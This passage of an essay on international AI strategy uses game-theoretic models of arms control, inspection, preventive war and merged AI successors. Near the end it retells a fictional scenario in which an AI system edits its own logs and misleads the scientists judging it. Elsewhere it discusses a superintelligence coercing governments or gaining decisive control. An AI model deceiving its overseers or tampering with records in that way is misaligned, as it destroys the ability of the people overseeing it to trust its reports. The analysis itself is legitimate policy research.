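| A switches | A gets 70, B gets 25 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

A does better by switching whatever B does. It gets 70 instead of 50 if B keeps the impartial AI, and 40 instead of 25 if B switches. B faces the same choice, so both switch and get 40 each, although they could have had 50 each by keeping the impartial AI.

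Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of such dilemmas for testing language models, includes one in which a defence minister negotiates with a rival over autonomous weapons. If both sides accept strict limits, they stay roughly equal, but the minister does best by pressing ahead while the rival holds back.

A may switch because it wants 70 or because it is afraid of getting 25, and B cannot tell which.

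The model assumes that each state cares only about its own share. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead writes a state's security as

U = m − ψ × m′

where m is the state's own AI capability, m′ is its rival's, and ψ measures how much the state minds the rival's strength. We can put shares of the oil field in place of capability. With ψ = 0.5, switching while the other state holds back gains 32.5, up from 20, and the benefit of mutual restraint over mutual switching falls from 10 to 5. With ψ = 1, the benefit disappears, because states that care only about being ahead of each other are level in both cases.

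That paper uses its formula to argue that if work on alignment (making AI do what people intend) slows rivals down, they will cut it to the lowest workable level. The Department of War's January strategy seems to be an example, since it told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### Adding inspection

Now suppose that the two states agree to keep the impartial AI, and that inspectors detect a switch with probability p. A state that they catch pays a penalty F. If the other state complies, switching is worth 70 − pF on average, against 50 for complying, so it stops paying when

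pF > 20.

A penalty of 40 therefore deters switching only if the probability of detection is above one half. If inspectors would catch only one cheat in ten, the penalty has to exceed 200, which is twice the value of the oil field. The same condition also deters a state from switching after its rival has switched, since it would then gain only 15.

No authority stands above the two states to impose the penalty. Allies might impose sanctions. Otherwise the only penalty is that the other state switches too, which cuts the cheating state's payoff from 70 to 40. With a penalty of 30, the chance of detection has to exceed two thirds to deter cheating. Detection also has to come early enough for the response to make a difference.

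*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) solves a more detailed game about a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances undetected, and 1 if both race. A country caught in time falls back to the race. With these payoffs, a detection probability of about 32% is enough to deter cheating, because a country gains only 0.7 by cheating successfully and loses 1.5 if the pause becomes a race. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time, so inspection at this level works only on governments that calculate as the model assumes.

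Inspection also has to be worth its cost. In the oil-field example, neither state would pay more than 10 for it, because mutual restraint is worth only 10 more than mutual switching. Gan adds that inspection gets more expensive during a pause because computing power keeps growing. A follower that cheats at the start needs about 12 months to catch the leader, but one that cheats after two years needs under 6, so inspectors must work faster. In the main example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

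Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and says some of the underlying values are not based on evidence, so the dates are not forecasts. A more general result is that racing remains a stable outcome even with good inspection, because if each country expects the other to race, neither gains by stopping alone.

Under the kind of agreement Gan has in mind, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, which could reveal separate hardware. A separate objective may leave no such trace, because an impartial AI with a new instruction can run on the same chips as before. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* makes the broader point that a sufficiently advanced AGI may be undetectable and that copying it costs almost nothing. The detection probability may therefore be lowest for a separate objective, which is the kind of separation that matters most to the sceptic's claim.

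Inspectors could demand to see more, but the same machines hold military secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because the military and civilian uses of general-purpose systems are almost impossible to tell apart. It considers control of superintelligence more likely to succeed, since states could train it on separate computers from those that run their military AI, and inspectors would then see fewer secrets. An agreement to keep every army's AI impartial would not have that advantage, because inspectors would need to examine the military AI itself.

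### What the two-state model leaves out

The model leaves out accidents. Suppose each state-loyal system has a chance q of causing an accident that destroys the oil field for both states. Switching alone is then worth 70 × (1 − q), which falls below the 50 a state gets when neither switches once q exceeds about 29%. If the other state has switched, switching remains the better choice until q reaches about 38%. Between those values, each state wants to hold back only if the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the race to superintelligence this way, and in this range verification can work without any penalty. But a 29% chance of disaster is high, and a government that thought the risk was 5% would still switch.

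*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers the risk of catastrophe together with the speed of detection. It assigns cooperation a value of 1 and winning the race a value of, for example, 2. If detection is quick, the first state to break the agreement has about an even chance of winning; if it is slow, the chance may be much higher. Suppose that a race brings a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that both catastrophe and losing are worth nothing. Breaking the agreement is then worth less than cooperating (0.9) if the chance of winning is even, but more (1.44) if the chance is 80%.

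The model also leaves out distrust of the people who made the impartial AI. It assumes that each state gets 50. If A suspects that the makers favour B, and expects only 35, then A prefers even mutual switching, which gives it 40. Catching B's violations would not change A's mind, because A would need to inspect the impartial system and find it fair. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that an aligned AGI would carry its creator's values, so other states may resist it even if it works perfectly. In the comments, its writer asks what the United States would do if it knew that China was about to deploy a friendly AI aligned with the values of the Chinese Communist Party.

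*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models another case of hidden intentions, in which a state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and wants to signal that it will not abuse that advantage. Its rival does not know whether to believe the signal and may attack first. The oil-field model leaves this out because both states know all the payoffs and neither can attack early.

An agreement among more than two states has more parties that could break it. If ten states each comply with 95% probability, independently of one another, the chance that all ten comply is only about 60%. But eight or nine states can punish a cheater more heavily than one rival can. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is pessimistic. It predicts that in a world of many AGIs that faithfully follow their owners' orders, whoever attacks first will probably win.

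That would also remove the benefit of repetition. If A and B faced the same choice every year, and a single violation ended the agreement for good, a state that violated it would gain 20 once and lose 10 every year afterwards. Complying is better for a state that values next year's payoff at least two thirds as much as this year's. But if the first violation wins the whole contest, the violator never faces those later losses.

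### The argument from competition

A commenter on *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that armies and police will have to rely heavily on AI, or they will fall behind criminals and other states that use it. This is probably the most common reason for building military AI, and it is hard to dismiss, because an army that picks its targets without AI may well lose to one that uses it.

The reply is that states need such AI because of what other states do, so an agreement could remove the need. If no army has AI for choosing targets, none needs it to keep up. The same commenter partly accepts this, suggesting that near the end of a race, states might spend a large part of their wealth on the latest AI only to keep rivals from overtaking them, and would then all have a reason to slow down together. The oil-field model gives the same result if the inspection condition holds.

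The reply works less well for the police, because criminals don't sign treaties. Police forces would keep capable AI even under a perfect agreement between armies, and some of it could help an army too. A government might use a system built to track gang members to track enemy officers. This brings back the problem of telling civilian and military AI apart.

Competition gives a state a reason to want capable AI, but it could get that capability from an impartial system that it trusted to defend it. It needs AI with its own objective only if it wants an advantage over its rivals or doubts that the impartial system would protect it. That doubt is reason enough even for a peaceful government. The commenter adds that automated armies and police forces could make a coup much easier if their AI were not properly aligned. A government that builds a loyal system out of fear of its neighbours therefore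 also has to consider whom that system would obey at home.

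## Whether one system could gain control over states

Even if every government wants its own loyal AI, one system might still gain authority over every state. Governments could agree to give it that authority. The system, or the people who control it, could also take that authority by force.

### A world state by agreement

*Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), by the political scientist Alexander Wendt, argues that governments will eventually accept a common authority, for reasons unrelated to AI. Wendt defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, and he thinks two pressures lead towards it. The first is military technology. As weapons become more destructive, states have more to lose from war and find it harder to protect themselves alone, so they have reason to pool their defence. The second is what he calls, following Hegel, the struggle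 for recognition. People and groups want others to accept them as equals and will fight those who refuse. An order that denies some of them this standing is unstable, and the pressure to change it lasts until a common authority guarantees recognition to everyone.

Wendt expects this to happen in stages, with states first accepting one another's sovereignty, then giving up war as a way to settle disputes, then defending one another against attack. He guesses the whole process will take another 100 to 200 years. States could keep their own armies as long as a common structure could command them against an aggressor, so the result would be one of the more permissive singletons that Bostrom's definition allows.

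Vaughn Shannon made the main objection in a 2005 reply, arguing that "inevitable" leaves no room for choice. If leaders shape the international order by how they treat one another, as Wendt himself had long argued, they can also stop at an early stage or go back, even under pressure to continue.

The process could stop once states have nuclear weapons. James Fearon discusses North Korea in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House. North Korea's economy is tiny, and its population is less than half of South Korea's and 2% of China's. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have needed a powerful ally to survive. Now it can deter an invasion by itself, so it has much less reason to entrust its protection to anyone else. The first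 of Wendt's pressures may therefore weaken once weapons become destructive enough.

Even if Wendt is right, his argument gives limited support to the idea that an AGI could govern the world. His world state depends on people recognising one another as equals, and people elsewhere would probably see a system built by one country as rule by that country. By the same reasoning, a world empire would be unstable, because the conquered would keep struggling for recognition. His timescale is also much longer than most forecasts for AGI, so AGI would probably arrive before there was a common authority to take charge of it.

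Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND collection, calls a centralised AGI under United Nations control politically and technically implausible. She prefers a looser arrangement in which governments and companies build separate AI systems for simulating crises and agree on how to test them and format their results. They would join voluntarily and keep their secrets. This seems much easier to negotiate, but only because the participants wouldn't give up any authority.

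A superintelligence might also persuade governments to give it control, though persuasion that strong would be closer to coercion than to consent. In *The Singleton Paradox*, an article in a US military journal, Zweibelson (2023) imagines that a system built by one country could persuade the others to abandon their own projects and unite under its protection. He also imagines humanity living in something like a zoo whose bars people cannot perceive.

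### How a lead could become decisive

The argument that one system could gain control over states by force depends on a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first developer of superintelligence will gain such an advantage.

1. AI systems learn to do most of the work of AI research, so progress no longer depends on the number of human experts.
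2. The leading developer's AI improves its successors faster than rivals can improve theirs, and a small lead grows.
3. The leader uses its AI to design and mass-produce weapons, such as coordinated drone swarms, cyberweapons that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and missile defences that work.
4. The leader can then disarm everyone else at little cost to itself and stop all other AI programmes, by threats or by force.

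Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in a 2024 series of essays. As Amadori and colleagues quote him, if AI rapidly improves itself, it is plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because the leader might have substantially superhuman systems while its rival's were still roughly human-level. He thought this advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents because, for example, robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

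The faster AI improves, the larger the advantage a country gains from a given head start. If two countries' AI improves at the same exponential rate and one is three months ahead, the leader's AI is about 19% more capable if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. This ratio stays constant as long as both improve at the same rate. For the lead to keep growing, as the second step requires, progress must speed up over time, or the leader must stop its rival from copying or stealing its methods. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

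*The Manhattan Trap* sets two conditions for a decisive military advantage. First, AI capability must leap suddenly, because if progress is gradual, rivals can keep up with their own projects, or see where the leader is heading and interfere in time. Second, superintelligence must undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly separates "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue others without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at that state's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would give one system control over all states, but subnuclear dominance could still give it control over many of them, since most countries have no nuclear weapons and some have no ally that would use nuclear weapons for them.

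### Fearon's defence of deterrence

Fearon doubts that any AI, including superintelligence, could meet the second condition. He argues that nuclear weapons are powerful because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To escape this threat, the AI's owner would need either a first strike that destroys practically every weapon or a nearly perfect defence.

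A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. If a country has 200 hidden warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13%. Raising the chance for each warhead to 99.9% gives about 82%, which still leaves nearly one chance in five that at least one warhead survives to destroy a city. Fearon adds that nobody could test the operation beforehand, so even a superintelligence could not estimate these probabilities reliably. The defender can also add decoys, which are much cheaper than warheads.

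My assumption that the weapons are independent matters because a single cyberattack on the command system could disable all of them at once. Fearon answers that the defender can isolate this system more rigorously from outside networks and use printed random codes for the messages it has to send. Disabling communications would also give the attacker only a temporary advantage, so it would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

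Missile defence has a similar problem. The attacker can use missiles that change course at random, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. A desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim.

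Fearon also points out that turning an idea for a weapon into a usable weapon requires building factories, training troops and settling thousands of disputes between organisations. This especially weakens Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of months, because a three-month lead in software may disappear while the leader is still building its first drone factory. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to remove this delay, but people would still have to build the first ones.

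According to Fearon, a surviving deterrent changes how a conflict is decided. Without nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually wins a war, but with them a conflict is more like an auction in which the two sides bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win that auction if it cares more about the outcome, and a government fighting for its existence usually does.

He acknowledges some of his argument's limits. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He also accepts that a state whose AI could find every weakness in its rival's military networks, while hiding its own, might gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while. Rendall and colleagues object that he discounts superintelligence partly because it is hard to conceive of, which does not make it improbable. They cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who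 attribute godlike powers to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues suggest that speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

That comparison makes it hard to predict either dominance or deterrence with confidence. For AI that is somewhat better than human experts, Fearon's case seems stronger to me because his countermeasures use existing technology and the attacker has to defeat all of them at once. Nobody has good evidence about what would happen with vastly more capable AI.

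Deterrence might also work differently on an AI than on a government. An AI that cared only about its own survival would have no cities to lose, so its opponents would have to threaten its data centres. A benevolent AGI would be easier to deter than most governments, because it would care about the people in every city, including those in the state threatening it. A ruthless leader could exploit this concern to resist the AGI.

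### Why a rival might attack first

Even if one state could eventually gain a decisive advantage, its rivals might not wait for that to happen. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave the standard account of this problem, the bargaining model of war. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. They might fail to reach it because each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not. They might also fail because of the commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength.

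Take two states, A and B, that dispute a territory worth 100 in each of four periods. A war costs each side 10, and the winner keeps the territory for all the remaining periods. If each side has an even chance of winning, a war at the start is worth

0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190

to each of them. Splitting the territory evenly gives each 200, so they have no reason to fight.

Now suppose that A is about to finish an AGI that will raise its chance of winning to 90% from the second period onwards. At that point 300 will be left to fight over, and a war will be worth only 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20 to B, so A will need to offer B no more than 20 for the last three periods. Even if A lets B have the whole 100 in the first period, peace gives B 120 in total. War now gives B 190, so B attacks.

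This assumes that A can dictate the later terms. If B were the better negotiator, it could get as much as 40 for those three periods, because A would settle for the 260 it could expect from fighting at that point. But B's total would then be 140, still much less than 190.

Both sides would do better if A could commit to keeping its promises. Suppose A gives B the first 100 and promises it 35 in each later period. B then gets 205 and A gets 195, and both prefer this to a war worth 190. But once the AGI works, A can get 260 by breaking the promise and fighting, or 195 by keeping it. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe A, even if A's leaders are sincere today.

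A smaller shift in power would not cause a war. If A's later chance of winning is a, and A sets the later terms, peace is worth up to

100 + 300 × (1 − a) − 10 = 390 − 300a

to B. This falls below 190 only when a is greater than two thirds. B can therefore live with a rival that becomes somewhat stronger, but not with one that is about to become dominant.

B may also be unsure whether the AGI will work. If it fails and the odds stay even, a war in the second period would be worth 140 to B, so peace would give B up to 240 in total. If r is the chance that B assigns to the AGI's success, peace is worth 120r + 240(1 − r), and B prefers war when r is above about 42%. B's decision therefore depends on what it believes about the AGI. The strategist Karl Mueller similarly argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could lead to an attack even if such a strike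 were technically impossible.

Nuclear weapons make the losses from war much larger. If each side would lose 1,000 in a war, B would rather give up the whole territory than fight, and A would not start a war over 300 later either. As long as both deterrents survive, a preventive war makes no sense. But if B expects A's AGI to destroy its deterrent, B must choose between a terrible war now and helplessness later, and some governments might choose the war. Fearon's technical argument therefore matters for peace, because if it is right, a state cannot gain control by force and its rivals have less reason to stop it from trying.

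Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with another nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly. They also think an AI race could make the existing dispute over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's advanced chips, more dangerous.

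### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an option for states between war and submission. It predicts that states will threaten to sabotage any project that aims at a monopoly on power, and that this threat will deter them all from seeking one. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could start with covert operations that degrade a training run and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. To keep the arrangement stable, the paper recommends that states make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

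In the example above, sabotage does not have to be certain to work. If A's AGI would otherwise definitely succeed, an operation with a 60% chance of stopping it reduces r to 40%, just low enough for B to prefer peace. But this calculation leaves out A's response. If A treats the sabotage as an act of war, B gets the war it was trying to avoid, and A might be better prepared for it.

Analysts disagree about whether sabotage would work at all, and Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but a country has to sabotage an AGI before it is strong enough to protect itself. The country must therefore recognise the danger in time, and if Aschenbrenner is right, it may have only months to do so. That pressure makes false alarms likely.

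Mueller adds that some attacks would be hard to attribute. Everyone would notice a missile strike on a data centre, but a state might never find out who had corrupted its training run or killed one of its engineers. A state cannot credibly threaten to retaliate if it does not know whom to punish. This makes covert sabotage tempting and could lead to a steady series of attacks that nobody admits to.

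Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the collection, proposes that a coalition of states threaten force only as a last resort, against a government that breaks agreed safety standards. Governments would then know in advance which actions could lead to an attack. This requires an agreement, but it seems safer than leaving each state to guess whether its rival is trying to dominate the world.

A peacekeeping AGI would also face the threat of sabotage, so its makers would have to convince every rival able to stop them that their project was different, or finish it before anyone did.

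### Racing or holding back

Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States get far enough ahead to use part of its lead to make the AI safe. Once its rivals could see that they would lose, it would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in exchange for limits on their own programmes. This could be a good offer for China if China could trust it. But A could not make the same promise believable in the example, and the United States would likewise have the least reason to keep it just when it became strongest.

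Rendall and colleagues add that the plan seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then intimidate China or disarm it with acceptable losses. They see three risks in a race: a country may lose it, it may cause a war, or humanity may lose control of the AI. They consider loss of control the worst, and a peace-oriented AGI built in a hurry would carry the same risk. They also doubt that there is a race to win yet, because China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. If the United States raced, that could give China a reason to start racing too.

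*The Manhattan Trap* reaches a similar conclusion from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. If that is true, rivals have good reason to attack before a developer finishes building it. They would hold off only if they did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the developer had got, or thought they had a good chance of winning themselves. If they do not understand the stakes, there is no need to race. They are unlikely to be unaware of the developer's progress, because a project of this size would show up in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. If they think they have a good chance of winning, the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

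Spying makes the developer's position worse. The developer will not stay ahead for long if rivals can steal its work, but rivals who cannot steal it may decide that force is the only option left.

The paper also explains why a government might race despite all this. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of a fatal loss of control, but that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they regard as equally bad. They will then build it themselves. An agreement that reduced the 20% to below 10% would change their decision, even if they cared only about their own country. But the argument depends on what leaders believe. A leader who agrees with Fearon that deterrence will survive has little reason to race or attack, and a leader who underestimates the danger may race anyway.

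Kreps thinks the race is most dangerous before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got and assume the worst. She therefore prefers fast progress that other governments can observe, through published evaluations and measures of computing power, to slow progress in secret. Once AGI exists, she thinks it could act as "cognitive infrastructure", helping leaders predict how a rival will interpret a blockade or where sanctions might lead. Brundage disagrees about speed, because he thinks competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and that faster progress would make the consequences worse.

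Kreps's proposal would help prevent wars that start from a misunderstanding. If B thinks A's AGI has a 60% chance of success and the real chance is 20%, better information prevents an attack. But the same openness could cause a war if B believed the chance was 20% and then learned it was 90%. In the original example, B has full information and attacks because of it. Transparency can correct a mistaken fear of being dominated, but if the fear is justified, A has to give B some lasting protection.

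### When the AGI means well

Zweibelson comes closest to asking what would happen if a benevolent AGI were about to take charge. His "singleton paradox" is that a superintelligent system in control of everything might end war, but the attempt to create it could cause a catastrophic war, and nobody can predict what the system would do once in power. He distinguishes a system that protects all of humanity from one that puts its makers' population first. The makers' rivals may be unable to tell which kind it is. He asks whether states that suspected the second kind might strike first and program their own systems to attack.

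Zweibelson expects the first superintelligence to try to stop any competing system from appearing, possibly through persuasion or a nuclear first strike. A system with good intentions might also try to stop competitors. He calls an alliance of governments against all such systems the most far-fetched outcome, because humanity has never prevented a technology like this. Much of his argument assumes that no human safeguard could contain a superintelligence, but he gives little evidence for this. His worry about suspicious rivals doesn't need that assumption, because they could fear a system even if its makers fully controlled it.

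A tabletop war game gives this worry some support, though its evidence is limited to the choices of players. *The Manhattan Trap* reports that the runners-up in the game's simulated AI race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game's designers concluded that without an earlier treaty protecting other states' autonomy, those states could see the deployment of radically transformative AI as an existential threat. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* reaches much the same view by argument alone.

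In principle, a benevolent AGI could solve the commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help states to make binding commitments. Suppose A builds an AGI that will enforce an even split of the territory in all four periods, whatever A's later leaders want. If the AGI works as promised, B gets 200, which is better than war. If it secretly serves A, B gets 50 in the first period and only 20 afterwards, or 70 in total. With t as the probability that the AGI is honest, B accepts only when

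70 + 130t > 190,

so it has to be more than 92% confident. A could reduce this to about 78% by giving B the whole first period and somewhat more than a third of the rest, but a bigger concession would leave A worse off than a war.

These are high levels of confidence to have in a system that a rival built. B would also have to reach them before the AGI was finished, because afterwards B could do little if it had misjudged the system. Inspections would help, although inspectors who learned enough to trust the system might also learn how to sabotage it. If war were worse for B than in the example, B would need less confidence to accept the AGI. That might produce peace, but B would be submitting out of fear, and by Wendt's reasoning it would keep looking for a way out.

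The makers could reassure their rivals by designing the AGI so that it could never threaten a nuclear deterrent. Nuclear powers would then have much less reason to attack the project, and the AGI might still protect weaker countries from invasion by one another. But it could not force a nuclear power to do anything its government considered a threat to its survival. To control those states without their consent, the AGI would need the power to disarm them, and they would have the strongest reason to destroy it while it was acquiring that power.

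## Whether AI systems with different objectives could keep a stable peace

If no system gains control over the nuclear powers, and several states each run a capable AI serving its interests, the systems' objectives would conflict where the states' interests do. That wouldn't make war inevitable. In the bargaining model of war, wars start because rivals disagree about who would win or can't trust each other's promises. Several writers on AI expect AI systems to handle both problems better than governments do.

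### Programs that read each other's code

The basic idea comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), which describes a game in which each player submits a program instead of a move. A program is a file that other programs can read, so each player's program can look at the other's before it acts.

The oil-field dilemma between A and B shows what this changes. Both states now have loyal systems, so let cooperating mean that a system keeps its troops out of the field, and defecting mean that it sends them in. The payoffs are the same as before: 50 each if both cooperate, 40 each if both defect, and 70 for a lone defector while the other side gets 25. In an ordinary game both defect. Now let each side submit this program:

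*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If A and B both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, they get 50 each. If A submits anything else, B's program defects, and A gets 40 at most. This is a program equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing its program while the other keeps its own. It requires no court, outside penalty or second round. B's program responds before A can collect the 70 it would get by defecting while B cooperates, whereas inspectors catch cheating after it happens, if at all.

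Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs can sustain any outcome of a game that gives each player at least as much as it could get if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the oil-field game that minimum is 40. An even split meets it, but so does an arrangement in which B always cooperates and A defects 40% of the time, which gives A an average of 58 and B an average of 40. The two sides can enforce a deal by reading each other's code, but they still have to agree on which deal.

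AI systems with different objectives might also fail to make a stable peace. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that every equilibrium of an ordinary game remains an equilibrium when players submit programs that can read each other's code, because the programs can ignore their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that always defect are therefore also an equilibrium.

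Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, because B's program will defect if A's programmers add even a blank line to theirs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses more robust programs. One of them cooperates without running a simulation with some small probability, say 10%. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating and the rest copy it. A program that always defects would get 70 one time in ten and 40 the rest of the time, for an average of 43, which is less than it would get by cooperating. With three players, however, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average and the number grows without limit, so this simple design would fail among three major AI powers.

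*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) has started to test language models in games of this kind. But an army's AI would be far more complex than a program of a few lines, so results from these games are weak evidence of how it would behave.

### A common successor

AI systems might also merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them to two corporations that want to cooperate. If the corporations trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with information the other keeps secret. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get managers to act in the owners' interests. Dai suggests that merging may suit AIs better than companies because two AIs could create a third to serve them both. Unlike a manager, the third AI would presumably have no career interests of its own.

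Suppose that the systems of A and B dispute 100 units of some resource. A's system has a 60% chance of winning a war and B's has 40%, and the war would destroy 30 units. The winner would take the remaining 70, so A expects

0.6 × 70 = 42

and B expects 0.4 × 70 = 28. If they build a common successor that gives A 60 and B 40, A gains 18 and B gains 12 compared with war. In fact any division that gives A between 42 and 72 is better for both than fighting.

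The successor needs an objective, and the obvious choice is a weighted sum of its parents' objectives:

U = 0.6 × (value to A) + 0.4 × (value to B)

Two governments could agree on weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and be badly surprised by the result, because those weights may not produce the 60/40 deal. If each state values every unit equally, the successor will give all 100 units to A, because a unit counts for 0.6 in A's hands and only 0.4 in B's. The division comes out at 60 and 40 if the value each state places on its units grows logarithmically, so that each extra unit is worth less to a state the more it already has. Otherwise the designers have to write the division into the objective directly.

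A merger would also end the dispute permanently, at least in principle. Two armed systems that have agreed to a 60-40 split can reopen the dispute whenever their relative strength changes, but after a merger neither original system would exist to reopen it.

### Proof that the code is real

All of this depends on each side showing the other its real system. Tennenholtz assumes both programs run on a shared computer, so the program each player submits is the one that runs. Rival armies have no such computer, so an army could show its rival one system and secretly run another.

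Even an honest copy would be hard to interpret. Tennenholtz's program compares two short texts, but a large AI model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet reliably read its objective from them. A more capable AI might be able to, but each side would have to trust that AI.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a fictional scenario in which this could go wrong. The US president orders two rival AI systems to test each other for hidden goals, and they run hundreds of tests in a week. The honest system becomes confident that the other is working against its own makers. But the dishonest system has already edited its own logs, and it points out everything that looks suspicious in the honest system's records. The human scientists who compare the two sets of findings can't tell which to believe.

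Human control of AI systems is another obstacle to a stable peace. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a 2019 post, Dai thinks that a corrigible AI, meaning one that people can shut down or change, would seemingly be unable to merge with one that isn't corrigible, or isn't corrigible in the same way. Ordinary promises have the same problem. If A's president can replace A's system tomorrow, B learns little by reading its code today. The control that protects A's citizens from their own AI therefore also makes that AI's commitments hard to believe. The White House's June memorandum requires this kind of control, since it demands that government be able to steer military AI.

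The two governments could share control of the successor, for example by each holding a key and requiring both keys for any change. But this works only once the old systems are gone. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a way to replace them without the two sides having to trust each other. They design the successor together and install it gradually on both sides' hardware, while monitoring each other's progress. Suppose each side has 100 units of hardware, and one breaks the agreement when 30 of its units run the successor. It would then have to fight those 30 units and its rival's 100 with its remaining 70. The successor would also search for hidden data centres on both sides.

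The early stages are riskier if one side is stronger. Suppose that A has 60 units of hardware and B has 40. If A breaks the agreement after replacing a fraction r of its hardware, the two sides are equally strong when

60 × (1 − r) = 40 + 60 × r,

which gives r = 1/6. Until a sixth of A's hardware has changed over, A could still go back on the deal and be the stronger side. With 80 units against 20, that period lasts until 37.5%. B might reasonably ask A to go first.

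*AI 2027* says that co-designing the successor is impossible today but should be easy once people can reliably align superintelligence. Developers who can make an AI follow a specification can also make it follow a treaty. That seems right, but the optimistic argument then applies only after somebody has solved alignment, the hardest problem in the field, and rival systems might spend years in a standoff before that happens.

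### Disagreement about who would win

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination can happen even between systems with the same objective. For example, two systems trying to prevent a collision at sea may turn their ships toward the same side. Conflict is the bigger danger between systems loyal to different states. Hammond and colleagues list information asymmetries first among the risk factors.

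In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein explains how such asymmetries could lead to war between AI and humanity. He argues that the two sides would find it unusually hard to agree on who would win. Much of his reasoning also applies to two AI systems. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory, AI systems behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training, and there are no earlier wars between them to learn from.

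Other parts of his argument don't apply to two AI systems. He expects humans and AIs to analyse evidence in very different ways, and to have different weaknesses because humans are made of carbon and AIs of silicon. Two AI systems with similar training might reason similarly and so agree about the odds more easily than two general staffs do.

It also matters how much the two systems disagree about who would win. In the example above, a bargain exists as long as their expected gains from war add up to less than 100. If both systems believe they have a 75% chance of winning, each expects 52.5 from fighting, and no division can satisfy both. If each believes it has a 60% chance, each expects 42, and many divisions would satisfy both. But if the war were fought mostly by hacking and destroyed only 10 units, each would expect 54 at the same 60%, and no bargain would be possible. Less destructive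 wars are better for the people who live through them, but smaller mistakes about who would win are enough to prevent a bargain.

The systems could share information to resolve the disagreement, but both have a reason to bluff. If each side's share matches its odds of winning, B's system gets 50 instead of 40 by persuading A's system that the sides are evenly matched. Goldstein expects bluffing to have a larger effect than usual when capabilities are so uncertain.

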